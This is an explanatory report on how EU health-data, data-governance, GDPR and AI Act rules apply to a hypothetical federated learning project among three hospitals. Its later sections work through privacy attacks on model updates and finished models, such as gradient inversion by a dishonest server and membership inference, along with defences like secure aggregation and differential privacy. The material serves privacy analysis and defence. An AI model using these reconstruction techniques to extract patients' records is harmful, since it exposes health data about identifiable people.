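The regulation also deals with several other causes of data islands. A hospital must supply data even if they contain trade secrets, though it can ask for protection, and the access body must refuse access if it cannot control a serious risk to those secrets. Fees may cover the hospital's costs of preparing the data. Electronic health record systems must be able to export and receive data in a common European format, which addresses incompatibility more directly than any change in controller or processor roles. A holder that deliberately obstructs access, for example to keep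 data from a rival, risks daily penalty payments.

National differences shrink but remain. Member states may set stricter rules for genetic and other molecular data, and for data from wellness apps and biobanks, but this option does not cover ordinary patient records. If hospital B were in another country, the applicant would file one application, and the system would forward it to that country's body. Each body would still decide on its own data, though it may recognise the other's permit.

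The EHDS helps developers but somewhat reduces patients' control. Because it relies on opt-outs rather than consent, a company could use the coded record of a patient of hospital A who has never heard of the EHDS, even if she would have refused that company. However, the company never receives a copy to keep, and a public body checks its purpose. These safeguards protect her better than many private data-sharing contracts would.

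The rules on secondary use do not help a project that starts now, because they apply only from 26 March 2029, and from 26 March 2031 for some types of data, including genetic data and data from clinical trials. Member states have until 26 March 2027 to name their access bodies, and the Commission has until then to set the requirements for secure environments. The Commission has asked for comments on draft technical rules for HealthData@EU, the network that will link the national bodies, according to forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission*. The EHDS also covers only health data, so it does not help banks or retailers that want to combine customer records.

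### Data intermediaries

The Data Governance Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/868, applies to more than health but compels much less. It regulates three kinds of go-between, summarised in a 2026 draft by the Council of the EU. The first kind helps others reuse protected data held by public bodies, under controlled conditions. Data intermediation services connect people or organisations that have data with those that want to use it. Data altruism organisations handle data that people or organisations volunteer for the general good.

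An intermediary could help hospitals A, B and C find partners and agree on terms, and its neutrality might reassure a small hospital that distrusts a larger one. But the Act gives nobody a legal basis for processing personal data, so the hospitals would need the same grounds for sharing as before. The intermediary would also be a controller or a processor, depending on what it decided about the processing.

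The Digital Omnibus would merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, a separate EU law on access to data, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* objects that this risks leaving the safeguards in place only in name. Intermediation services must now register, and EDRi regards registration as a trust label backed by enforceable duties. The objection has force because a hospital that cannot inspect an intermediary's systems depends on someone else having checked them. The merger is still a proposal, so the Data Governance Act governs any intermediary the hospitals use now.

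## Who is controller and who is processor in federated learning

The European Health Data Space will not supply records for this kind of project before 2029, but hospitals A, B and C could already train a shared model without combining their files. In federated learning, each hospital (a "participant") trains the model on its own records and sends only the changed weights to an "aggregator", which combines them. The software company would be the obvious aggregator in the readmission project. The GDPR doesn't use these engineering terms, so the parties' legal roles still depend on who decides why and how to process the patients' data.

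### One round of training

Malpetti and colleagues break the process into six steps. For the three hospitals it would run like this:

1. The company creates a first version of the model, with starting values for its weights.
2. It sends this version to each hospital.
3. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, which changes the weights.
4. Each hospital returns its changed weights, its "update", to the company.
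5. The company averages the three updates into a new shared model.
6. It sends the new model to the hospitals, which begin again at step 3.

According to the AEPD, the cycle ends after a fixed number of rounds or once the shared model performs well enough. The usual way of averaging gives each participant influence in proportion to its number of records:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

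Here $w_k$ are the weights that hospital $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of its records, and $n$ is the total number of records, 20,000. The table follows a single weight, which sets how much each earlier admission adds to a patient's predicted risk.

| Hospital | Records | Share | Weight returned | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| B | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
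| C | 3,000 | 0.15 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Shared model | 20,000 | 1.00 | | 0.26 |

Earlier admissions raise the predicted risk at A and B but lower it at C. The shared weight is 0.26, which is closest to B's value but higher than it would be if A didn't have the most records. If each hospital had counted equally, it would have been 0.13. The company repeats the calculation for every weight in the model, and all three hospitals start the next round from the result. From the second round on, each hospital therefore trains a model that the other two hospitals' records have already shaped.

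Malpetti and colleagues put the exchanges at a few megabytes, rising to 150 MB for large image models. A simple readmission model with 20 facts per patient would need to exchange only about 20 numbers per round.

### Variants that change the roles

The three hospitals hold the same kinds of facts about different patients, so their training is called horizontal federated learning. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different kinds of facts about the same people. Suppose hospital A wanted to train a model with a home-care service that records how often nurses visited A's former patients. Neither could build that model alone, so an authority could easily find that they decide on the training together.

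Before training starts, the hospital and the service would also have to find out which patients they have in common. The AEPD mentions private set intersection, a technique that finds the entries two lists share without either party handing over its list. But if the service learns which of its clients are on the hospital's list, it learns that they were hospital patients, which is health data. The hospital would need a lawful reason for the matching even if the training raised no problem.

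In a "cross-silo" project, a few organisations with large data sets all take part in every round. In a "cross-device" project, the server uses only some of the thousands or even millions of phones or watches in each round. An organisation can take on a controller's duties, but a phone's owner is usually the person the data are about, and the GDPR does not cover purely private activity. Responsibility in cross-device projects therefore falls mainly on the company that runs them.

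In some systems, the participants send their updates directly to each other and do the averaging themselves. These systems have no aggregator to act as a processor, and every hospital receives the others' updates. Malpetti and colleagues know of no project in bioinformatics that works this way.

They also describe a system with two servers. Each hospital adds random noise to its contribution, then sends the noisy version to one server and the noise to the other. The first server adds up the noisy contributions and subtracts the total noise, which it gets from the second. Neither server's operator can recover a hospital's true contribution unless the two collude, so the hospitals would need two independent processors. If the software company ran both servers, it could recover each hospital's contribution.

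### Who decides at each step

*Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* (Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues, 2024) describes how little an aggregator can control. The aggregator can choose which participants to include in a round, and check and combine their updates. But it cannot inspect their records, and the participants decide how, where and when to store them. It can tell participants how to prepare their data, but it cannot easily verify that they have followed its instructions.

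A party can be a controller under the GDPR without having access to the data, so physical control over the records does not determine the roles. The table therefore classifies the decisions in the readmission project by the EDPB's criteria. This classification is an inference.

| Decision | Who would normally take it | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts and who may use it | The hospitals together | Purpose |
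| Which facts and which patients to include | The hospitals together | Essential |
| Whether a hospital's records take part at all | That hospital | Essential |
| Type of model | The company proposes, the hospitals approve | Essential if it changes the data needed |
| Number of training steps between two exchanges | The company | Non-essential |
| Who receives the updates | The hospitals together | Essential if the updates are personal data |
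| Formula for averaging | The company | Non-essential |
| Leaving out a hospital's updates | Should be the hospitals | Probably essential |
| When to stop | The hospitals set a target, the company applies it | Essential where it fixes how long the training copies exist |

Excluding a hospital's updates determines whose data the project uses, so the hospitals should write the rule for exclusions and leave the company only to apply it. The AEPD notes that some systems vote on which local models to include, and that a server may give more weight to participants whose data have the right statistical profile. Suppose the company's software rejected hospital C's update because it differed so much from the others. C's data may be faulty, or its patients may really be different. Either way, the shared weight in the example would rise from 0.26 to 0.34, and the model would no longer reflect C's 3,000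 patients.

### Four arrangements

The same software can run under very different divisions of responsibility.

| Arrangement | Who sets the purpose | Who chooses the data | Likely roles in the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospitals run a common project | The three hospitals | The three hospitals | Hospitals joint controllers, company processor |
| The company designs a study that the hospitals join | Company and hospitals | The company, with the hospitals' agreement | All four joint controllers |
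| Each hospital does its own study | Each hospital | Each hospital | Each hospital sole controller |
| An app provider trains on users' phones | The provider | The provider | Provider sole controller, users data subjects |

#### A common project

The closest official example to the readmission project is in *What is the scope of the AI how-to sheets?* (2024), the English edition of guidance on AI development from the CNIL, the French data protection authority. In the example, several university hospitals, each until then a separate controller for its own data, choose the same federated learning protocol to develop an AI system that analyses medical images. The CNIL considers them joint controllers for the training because they determine its purpose together and its means by choosing the protocol and the data.

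The example has limited legal weight, since the guidance is not binding. When respondents complained that the guidance's examples were too prescriptive, the CNIL replied in *Public consultation* (2024) that the sheet on roles creates no new criteria and only illustrates the EDPB's guidelines. The example's weight therefore depends on how well it fits those guidelines, and it fits them closely. Each hospital trains on weights that come partly from the others' records, so the processing could not take place in that form without the decisions of all three.

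The hospitals in the CNIL's example are joint controllers because they choose a common protocol in order to benefit from each other's data. Hospitals that merely use the same method, such as three that each download the same open-source software and train separate models, are not joint controllers.

The CNIL's example has no aggregator. If the three hospitals hire the software company to average the model updates on their instructions, the company is their processor, at least if the updates are personal data. Hospital A's hosting contract would not cover this work. Because the company already stores A's records, A's local training would probably also run on the company's servers. The company would then need instructions from A to train on A's records and from all three hospitals to average the updates. It would also be the only party able to see both A's records and the updates from B and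 C, which is a good reason to assign training and averaging to different staff or to choose another aggregator.

#### The company's study

Suppose instead that the company wants a readmission tool to sell. It writes the protocol, picks the 20 facts and decides to use five years of discharges. The hospitals discuss the design, accept it and will use the finished model free of charge. They agree to the choice of data as well as the goal, and they want the model for their own wards, so all four parties are probably joint controllers for the training.

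A company that has hospitals train its product on its terms is a controller for that training, even if it receives only the weights. In the EDPB's example, a client that commissions a survey is likewise a controller, although it sees only the statistics. The company would have had no role in the training if hospital A had trained a model for its own wards and later sold the company the weights.

As a controller, the company needs its own legal basis and an exception from the Article 9 ban on using health data, although no record ever reaches it. Federated learning saves it from having to receive and secure 20,000 patient files, but Article 9 remains an obstacle to building a commercial product from them.

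A company that runs the server for free in return for the right to sell the model has its own purpose in the training, which can make it a controller even if it did not expect to be one. A hospital that receives a fee, follows the company's protocol and has no use for the model looks more like one that merely accepts a university's trial protocol, and it could be the company's processor for the study. It would still be the controller of its care records, so it would need a lawful reason to make them available.

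#### Separate studies

Each hospital can be a sole controller only if its training doesn't depend on decisions it takes with the others. For example, each hospital could train and publish its own model for its own reasons, and a researcher could later combine the published results in a meta-analysis. Malpetti and colleagues contrast this with federated learning, which builds one model in repeated rounds. They cite studies on genetic sequencing data in which federated learning came closer than meta-analysis to the results of a pooled analysis. Hospitals can therefore use meta-analysis to avoid being liable for one another, but the results will probably be less accurate.

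Hospitals that did only one round of averaging would still be joint controllers if they agreed beforehand on the 20 facts, the patients and the plan to combine the results, because they would have taken the main decisions together. The number of rounds affects how good the model is, but not whether the hospitals are joint controllers.

#### Phones

Truong and colleagues describe how Google trained the text prediction in its Android keyboard. In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the phones, each of them calculates an update from data stored on it, and the server averages the results. For services of this kind, Truong and colleagues treat the service provider as both controller and processor, the users as the data subjects, and the local model's weights, not the original training data, as the personal data.

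The provider is a controller because it decides that the phones should train a model, what the model is for and which data the training program reads. If it does the averaging itself, it is still only a controller, because a processor must be a separate body. If it rents a cloud server for the averaging, the cloud company may be a processor and need a contract under Article 28. Truong and colleagues, however, write that third parties do not have this role in federated learning.

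Their definition of the personal data is too narrow. The provider decided that the program on the phone would read what the user typed, so the provider is a controller for that step too. The AEPD also lists training on each device as a step where a federated system may process personal data. The provider therefore needs a legal basis for the training on the phone as well as for receiving the update. The data subjects can include people other than the users, since a message can mention a friend who never installed the app.

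Truong and colleagues regard the rights of access, erasure and objection as unnecessary in such a system, because the server does not keep individual updates and cannot separate one user's contribution from the rest. This is fair for the server but does not cover the phone, where the provider can stop further training when a user objects. Truong and colleagues themselves recommend that the app let users control their participation.

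Their scheme fits hospitals badly because it assumes that each participant is also the data subject. Hospital C is a participant, but it has 3,000 data subjects of its own. It also has a purpose in the training, lawyers to assess the protocol and the power to refuse. Treating the aggregator as the only controller would ignore all of this.

### What the AI Act adds

Woisetschläger and colleagues focus mainly on the AI Act, which makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for the quality of its training data. In federated learning, the aggregator has the model but the data stays with the participants. The paper concludes that only the aggregator should count as the provider, because the Act treats the system as a whole and has no equivalent of the GDPR's joint controllers. It calls for technical tools and binding terms and conditions that would let the aggregator take responsibility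 for data it cannot see.

This conclusion assumes that the aggregator supplies the model. If the three hospitals commission the model and use it under their own names, they are more likely than the aggregator to be its providers. The argument is stronger for a company that sells the finished product.

Woisetschläger and colleagues also argue that an aggregator's duties under the AI Act could affect who is controller and who is processor under the GDPR. To meet those duties, the aggregator may impose far-reaching requirements on how participants train the model and handle their data, which could make it a controller and the participants processors. The argument is convincing for the aggregator, because a company that dictates which records the hospitals use is taking decisions reserved for a controller. But hospitals that want the model for their own wards and can reject the requirements are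 better described as joint controllers than as processors.

If the company wants to remain a processor, it can propose data standards and let the hospitals decide whether to adopt them. Woisetschläger and colleagues accept that hospitals could take on part of the responsibility, since they already have procedures for keeping records and complying with the law. They see almost no scope for phone owners to do the same, who contribute little data and take part only briefly.

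### How real consortia divided the roles

Little evidence has been published on this question, and Malpetti and colleagues write that the literature rarely discusses the legal frameworks of federated consortia. Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues (2024) report one of the better documented cases, a European pilot, in *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation*. The team came mainly from the university hospital of LMU Munich, the Gemelli hospital in Rome and Cybernetica, an Estonian company with an information security research institute.

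Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. Each hospital splits its number into random pieces that add up to the original and gives one piece to each party. In the example below, the three hospitals do this with their contributions to the weight of 0.26.

| Contribution | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
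| A: 0.24 | 0.70 | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| B: 0.05 | −0.22 | 0.46 | −0.19 |
| C: −0.03 | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Total | 0.59 | −0.20 | −0.13 |

Each hospital announces only the total of its column, and 0.59 − 0.20 − 0.13 gives 0.26. No hospital has seen another's contribution.

The pilot nevertheless adopted the legal structure of ordinary data sharing. According to Malpetti and colleagues, the parties signed agreements like those between the sites of a multicentre clinical trial, because the legal assessment treated the secure computation as pseudonymisation, not anonymisation. All the data holders jointly controlled the consortium, were responsible for determining the purpose and means of the processing, and had to obtain approval from their own ethics committees. Under the EDPB's criteria, a technology partner that only ran the software for them would be their processor.

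*Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* argues instead that data can count as anonymised if the parties combine secure computation with encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, and that hospitals would then depend less on individually negotiated contracts. The pilot's approach was safer for its members because, if an authority later decided that the exchanged data were personal, they would already have the agreements and approvals that hospitals relying on anonymity would lack.

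Consortia would also need contracts for reasons other than data protection. Malpetti and colleagues advise them to agree on who owns the results and how to share any profits, what outside suppliers with access to the infrastructure must do, and how to handle patients who withdraw their consent. They also cite a consortium described by Sun and colleagues in 2022, in which the data owners signed a joint controller agreement and treated the server as a trusted, secure environment.

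In FEDERATED-PET, a French project on lung cancer, the hospitals still choose the patients. Doctors at ten hospitals create the local models. Marco Lorenzi of INRIA, France's national research institute for digital science, told the trade magazine DirectIndustry in 2023 that leaving the data in the hospitals solves "a governance problem". Olivier Humbert, the doctor who coordinates the project, told the magazine a week later that a hospital's active involvement includes identifying patients.

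Lorenzi is right that nobody has to take charge of a central archive, but somebody must still decide which patients' scans to use, and that is a controller's decision. On the CNIL's reasoning, the ten hospitals would be joint controllers for the training. INRIA would probably be one too if it helped design the study, because it has its own research interest in the new methods the project aims to develop.

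Each hospital in the readmission project would probably need approval from its own ethics committee, and one committee might refuse. If hospital B had to drop out, A and C could still train together with shares of 0.80 and 0.20, and no one would have to remove B's records from a common file. The joint arrangement should specify in advance whether the remaining hospitals may continue if one drops out.

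### What each hospital must still do

The AEPD states that decentralised training does not exempt anyone from data protection law. Hospital A still uses its patients' records for a new purpose when it trains the model on its own server, so most of the duties that apply to pooled data also apply here.

- **Legal grounds.** Each hospital needs a legal basis, an exception for health data and a purpose compatible with the original one. The argument that training is part of managing its own services gets weaker when the model will also serve other hospitals.
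- **Information.** Each must tell its patients about the training and the other joint controllers before it starts. The AEPD adds that people should learn of any risk that someone could reconstruct their data from what the participants exchange.
- **Amount of data.** Each must limit the records and facts it uses to what the model needs.
- **Security.** Each must protect its training copy and its connection to the aggregator. An attacker who gets into one hospital's system could feed in false data and damage the shared model for all three.
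- **Impact assessment.** Each must assess the risks beforehand. The AEPD expects federated learning to improve the result, because it makes the processing more proportionate.

Federated learning reduces the data that hospitals share, but the AEPD notes in a footnote that it does not reduce the amount each hospital uses. The hospitals can still cooperate to use fewer records. If a simple model needs 4,000 records, they could supply them in proportion to their size, with 2,400 from A, 1,000 from B and 600 from C.

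Checking the data is harder in federated learning than when the data are pooled. According to the AEPD, nobody can compare the sources with one another or examine the training data as a whole, so each participant has to check its own data and prepare them consistently. If the hospitals counted transfers differently, no one would notice by comparing their files. The protocol therefore has to define a readmission precisely, and each hospital has to test its own extract against that definition before the first round.

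A patient who successfully objects or asks for erasure must also be able to leave the project. Only her own hospital can find her record. It can delete her row from its training copy, and the next round will run without it. Her record's influence from earlier rounds remains in the weights at first, and whether the hospitals must address it depends on whether the model contains personal data.

The hospitals no longer have to justify giving one another their patients' records or hold 20,000 of them in one place. An attacker who broke into hospital B's server would find the records of at most B's 5,000 patients. Under joint control, a patient whose data leaked there might still try to claim compensation from A or C. Those hospitals would have a better chance than in a shared pool of proving that they were in no way responsible, because they had no part in running B's server.

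FLKit, an online guide to federated learning from Hasselt University in Belgium, assigns much of this work to the data protection officer, including the agreements between partners and ongoing compliance checks. It lists maintaining governance after a project's funding ends as a common difficulty. When the grant for the readmission model runs out, the company may still have stored updates and each hospital may still have a training copy, so the arrangement should name the person responsible for having them deleted and set a date.

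## Whether updates and finished models are still personal data

If hospitals A, B and C hire the software company only to average their updates, it is their processor only if the updates are personal data. If the updates are not personal data, the GDPR does not cover the averaging, and the company may have no GDPR role in that step. Whether the updates are personal data matters less for a company that helps decide the purpose and essential means of the training, because it is a controller either way.

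In their joint report of June 2025, the AEPD and the EDPS list three places in a federated system where personal data may occur.

| Place | In the readmission project | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | Each hospital's training copy, and the model it trains on that copy | The copy, certainly. The local model may retain parts of it |
| Exchange | The updates that travel between the hospitals and the company | Only if somebody could extract information about a patient from them |
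| Resulting model | The shared weights after the last round | The same test applies |

The controllers have to assess the exchange and the resulting model case by case, and should assess the exchange before the system starts. The AEPD and the EDPS expect that reconstructing training data from updates will be difficult and will recover only a fraction of the data, but they warn against assuming that updates or models are anonymous. Malpetti and colleagues are less concerned, arguing that the published attacks assume unrealistic access to models and data and that even basic security would make identification difficult. However, some attacks published in 2026 need much less access.

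### How an update can reveal a record

An update may consist of gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each weight moved slightly. In a simple readmission model, one patient's gradient for a weight is the prediction error multiplied by the patient's value for that fact. The model also has a bias, a constant that it adds to every patient's score, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone. Dividing one by the other recovers the fact:

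$$x_j = \frac{\partial L / \partial w_j}{\partial L / \partial b}$$

Here $x_j$ is the patient's value for fact $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, $b$ is the bias and $L$ is the loss. Suppose a 71-year-old with three earlier admissions came back to hospital, and the model had given her a 60% chance of doing so. The error is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. Her gradients are −28.4 for age, −1.2 for earlier admissions and −0.40 for the bias. Dividing the first two by the bias gradient gives her age, 71, and her number of earlier admissions, 3. The bias gradient's minus sign also shows that she came back, because the model can only underestimate the risk of someone who did.

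A second patient is 34, had no earlier admissions and did not come back. His predicted risk was 20%, so his error is +0.20. Adding his gradients to the first patient's gives −21.6, −1.2 and −0.20. Dividing the first two sums by the third gives an age of 108 and six earlier admissions, which describe neither patient. An attacker therefore has to separate the records in a batch, the group of records used to compute one gradient.

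In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with a dishonest server that manipulates the weights it sends out. In the type of neural network they attack, each first-layer unit reacts only to records on one side of a boundary set by its weights and bias. The server shifts these boundaries until an algebraic test confirms that only one record lies between two of them, and then the division works again. On tables of personal data, the attack recovered exact records and outcomes from large batches, including in some cases where earlier attacks had failed.

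Confirming a reconstruction also matters legally. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB describes someone who infers salaries from a staff data set and gets one employee's salary right, but cannot tell whose. It considers that technique too weak to identify anyone. An attacker who knows which reconstructions are correct does not have this weakness.

A server may be able to recover training data from the updates it receives without tampering with the model. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports tests of such attacks on eight collections of images and tables, using the gradients from a single round. An attacker who only read the gradients of an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of batches of up to 128 pictures from ImageNet, a standard photo collection. An attacker who also manipulated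 the model recovered more than 90% at batch sizes of several hundred. Earlier single-round attacks recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even with full control of the network's weights.

How well these attacks work depends on how the participants train. According to *Aegis* (2026), a paper on defences for medical projects, attacks that search for records matching an update work much less well when participants use large batches, go through their data several times before replying and hold differing data. Attacks that plant a specially built layer in the model work only if the batch has no more records than the layer has units. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) tested a dishonest server that recovers the text of hospitals' reports, and the server became less accurate as batches grew from 64 to 256. Diana and colleagues assume that participants accept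 any weights the server sends and reply with a single gradient over all their data. The hospitals can avoid both conditions by using software that rejects implausible weights and a protocol that requires several passes through the data before each reply.

A simple readmission model also makes it harder to reconstruct patients' records. With 20 facts per patient and a bias, hospital C sends 21 numbers that summarise 3,000 records, or 60,000 values, and many different files would produce the same 21 numbers. But an attacker may still recover a record by comparing two nearly identical summaries. Suppose the hospitals send plain gradients, a patient objects, and hospital C deletes her row. A dishonest server could send C the same weights before and after the deletion. The difference between the gradients summed over 3,000 and 2,999 records would be her gradient, and dividing it by its bias entry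 would recover all 20 facts about her. C's software should therefore never train twice on the same version of the model.

### Telling whether a patient was in the training set

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For the readmission model, a positive answer reveals that the person was an inpatient at one of the three hospitals, and for a model trained only on cancer patients, it reveals a cancer diagnosis.

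*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk for each patient in seven large clinical datasets, which included scans, electrocardiograms and electronic records. For each dataset, the team trained 200 models on random selections of about half the patients. Models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on, so the team compared the confidence of models trained on a given record with that of models trained without it. They scored each record from 0.5, where an attacker can only guess whether it was used in training, to 1.0, where the attacker is always right.

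Average scores were close to what guessing would produce, but in every collection a small group of patients had scores near 1.0. Bigger models exposed more people. In a collection of skin images, no patient scored 0.95 or higher with the smallest model, but one in ten did with the largest. Patients from groups with few records were often at greater risk. In the emergency-department records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole collection.

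The attacker needs to know a lot beforehand. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that this attack confirms a known person was in the data and does not uncover an unknown one. Knolle and colleagues found that success generally fell when the attacker had only part of the record, but some patients remained exposed to someone who knew just their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. An insurer or another hospital might know that much. The risk rose strongly with model size, and the networks in the main experiment had about 1.5 million weights, so a readmission model with 21 weights is probably much safer.

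Federated learning does not help against this attack, as Knolle and colleagues note, because the attacker only needs to query the finished model. Attackers can also exploit the updates. In *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, they use the participating centres' gradients to determine whether a given pair of scans was in the training data. The paper tests secure aggregation as a countermeasure.

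### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the company calculate the sum of the hospitals' contributions without seeing any individual contribution. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own. In the table, A and B have agreed on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on −3. The table uses the contributions that produced the shared weight of 0.26 in the averaging example.

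| Hospital | Contribution | Secret numbers | Sent to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | + 5 + 2 | 7.24 |
| B | 0.05 | − 5 − 3 | −7.95 |
| C | −0.03 | − 2 + 3 | 0.97 |
| Sum | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the method doesn't reduce accuracy. In practice the hospitals would draw them from an enormous range, so that a masked number reveals nothing about the original. The method does require more communication and is less tolerant of failures. If hospital B's connection broke after the hospitals had agreed on their secret numbers, the company would be left with 7.24 + 0.97, or 8.21, and would have to either remove B's masks or repeat the round.

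The method also makes the updates harder to check. The AEPD and the EDPS recommend looking for statistical outliers among the updates to detect false data that someone has fed into the training, but a company that sees only masked numbers cannot do this.

Secure aggregation doesn't hide the sum. Hospital A knows that it contributed 0.24, so it can work out that B and C together contributed 0.02. If A and B shared their contributions with each other, they could calculate C's exactly. If only two hospitals remained, each could calculate the other's contribution. *Aegis* also lists attacks that get around secure aggregation by manipulating the model so that one participant's data stand out in the sum. The finished model is the same with or without the masks, so it is equally open to membership inference.

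### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a result. Somebody adds random noise to the calculation so that any outcome is almost as likely without a given patient's record as with it. A method $M$ satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

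A small $\varepsilon$ means strong protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data, and then sees the model. That model is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely if the record was in the data as if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's certainty can therefore rise to at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The table also shows the limit for an attacker who starts at 1%.

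| $\varepsilon$ | Limit, starting at 50% | Limit, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

At $\varepsilon = 8$ the guarantee excludes almost nothing, although a real attacker may do far worse than the limit. The guarantee also covers only one record, and many patients have several. For a patient with three discharges, $\varepsilon = 1$ protects only as well as $\varepsilon = 3$ would for a single record, so the limit on an attacker's success rises from 73% to 95%. Knolle and colleagues saw this effect at $\varepsilon = 1$, where some patients with several records still scored above the limit for a single record, although risk fell as they strengthened the protection.

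This protection reduces accuracy. One standard method adds noise with an average size of $1/\varepsilon$ to a count of patients. At $\varepsilon$ = 1, the count of hospital C's 300 readmissions would be off by about one, which is harmless, but the count of its three cases of a rare condition would also be off by about one, an error of a third. Training requires much more noise because every number the hospitals release uses up part of the total $\varepsilon$. If they spread a total of 1 equally over 21 numbers in each of 30 rounds, each number would get 1/630, and the noise on a count would average 630, about twice C's number of readmissions. Engineers can add much less noise by accounting for all the releases together and accepting a tiny probability, $\delta$, that the limit fails. Knolle and colleagues set $\delta$ to one divided by the number of records. Accuracy still falls most for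 rare patterns, and the patients who show them may be those who most need protection.

The protection also depends on who adds the noise. If the company adds it after averaging, it has already seen the hospitals' updates. If each hospital adds its own, the noise partly cancels in the average, and a calculation that ignores this will overstate the protection. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* gives an example with seventeen sites, each adding noise at a nominal level of 0.8. The effective level in the average was only about 0.20, so the paper calls its reported privacy budget, the total $\varepsilon$, optimistic.

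### The company's role in averaging

Secure aggregation does not by itself take the company outside the GDPR, even though the company receives 0.97 and cannot find out that C's update was −0.03. The EDPB judges a processor's data from the controller's perspective, and C knows its own secret numbers and can remove them. If the update is personal data, the masked number is therefore personal data too, and the company is still a processor.

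Differential privacy could make the updates anonymous, provided that each hospital adds the noise before sending anything. To test whether a conclusion about someone depends on the data in question, the EDPB suggests that the controller compare two versions of the data, one produced with the person's record and one without it. If the conclusion is equally possible from both, it comes from general patterns and not from that person. Differential privacy with a small $\varepsilon$ guarantees nearly this for every record, so there is a good argument that the noisy updates are anonymous even for the hospital that made them. The company would then have no GDPR role in the averaging. The argument is untested because the EDPB has not said how low $\varepsilon$ would have to be.

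The hospitals would be wise to sign a processor contract anyway. It takes little work, since the company already has one with hospital A, and it protects the hospitals if someone later publishes a better attack.

### When a finished model is anonymous

In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB rejects the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It issued the opinion because the Irish authority reported that the national authorities had no common position. A developer can argue that a model contains no personal data because it has no rows to look up, only weights that express general relationships. The EDPB accepts that models usually contain no records that someone could isolate, but notes that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that researchers have extracted training data from some models.

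For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model, including by statistical inference;
- that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

The usual identifiability test applies, and authorities must also consider people who were never supposed to have the model. Because the test applies to each person, a low average risk is not enough. Knolle and colleagues' results show that a developer could accurately report that attacks on its model do little better than guessing on average, while a few patients remain almost completely exposed.

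A model that only hospital staff can use needs less testing than one that anybody can download. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

A controller that claims a model is anonymous has to supply the evidence. The EDPB tells authorities to look at how the developer selected and reduced the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attacks. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack that the test simulated. If the authority finds the documents unconvincing, it may conclude that the controller has broken its duty to prove compliance.

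The EDPB's list includes the ratio of training data to weights. The three hospitals' simple model would have about 950 records for each weight, which leaves little room to store individual patients' data. A neural network with 1.5 million weights would have 75 weights for each record. A small model can still be unsafe. Malpetti and colleagues cite a 2015 study that identified a person from a linear model using 25 genes, though they count it among the attacks that assume unrealistic access.

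### When the training was unlawful

If hospital B had no exception from the ban on using health data when it trained on its 5,000 records, an authority could order B to erase the data. If erasing part of the data set is not possible, the EDPB accepts that an authority may order erasure of the whole set or the model itself, if this is proportionate. The authority can consider the seriousness of the infringement, the risk to patients, the amount of data, and whether the controller could fix the problem by retraining. A and C could retrain a simple model without B with little effort. On the first-round figures, the weight for earlier admissions would then be 0.28 instead of 0.26.

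What happens to later use of the model depends on whether it contains personal data and who uses it. The EDPB discusses three cases.

If hospital B trains a model on unlawfully processed personal data, and the model still contains those data when B uses it on its own wards, an order to delete the data also stops B from using them in the model. Without such an order, the data protection authority has to decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful. If B relies on legitimate interests for the later use, the unlawful training counts in the balancing test, partly because patients would not expect that use.

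**Another controller uses a model that contains personal data.** If a fourth hospital, D, acquires the model, D is responsible for its own processing and must check how the developers trained the model. The EDPB expects D to ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It also expects D to check more closely if the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law. An authority may take that declaration into account, but D can't treat it as proof.

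If a developer trains a model unlawfully but truly anonymises it before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation. When a hospital ward enters a new patient's details, the GDPR applies to those details, but the unlawful training does not make this new processing unlawful.

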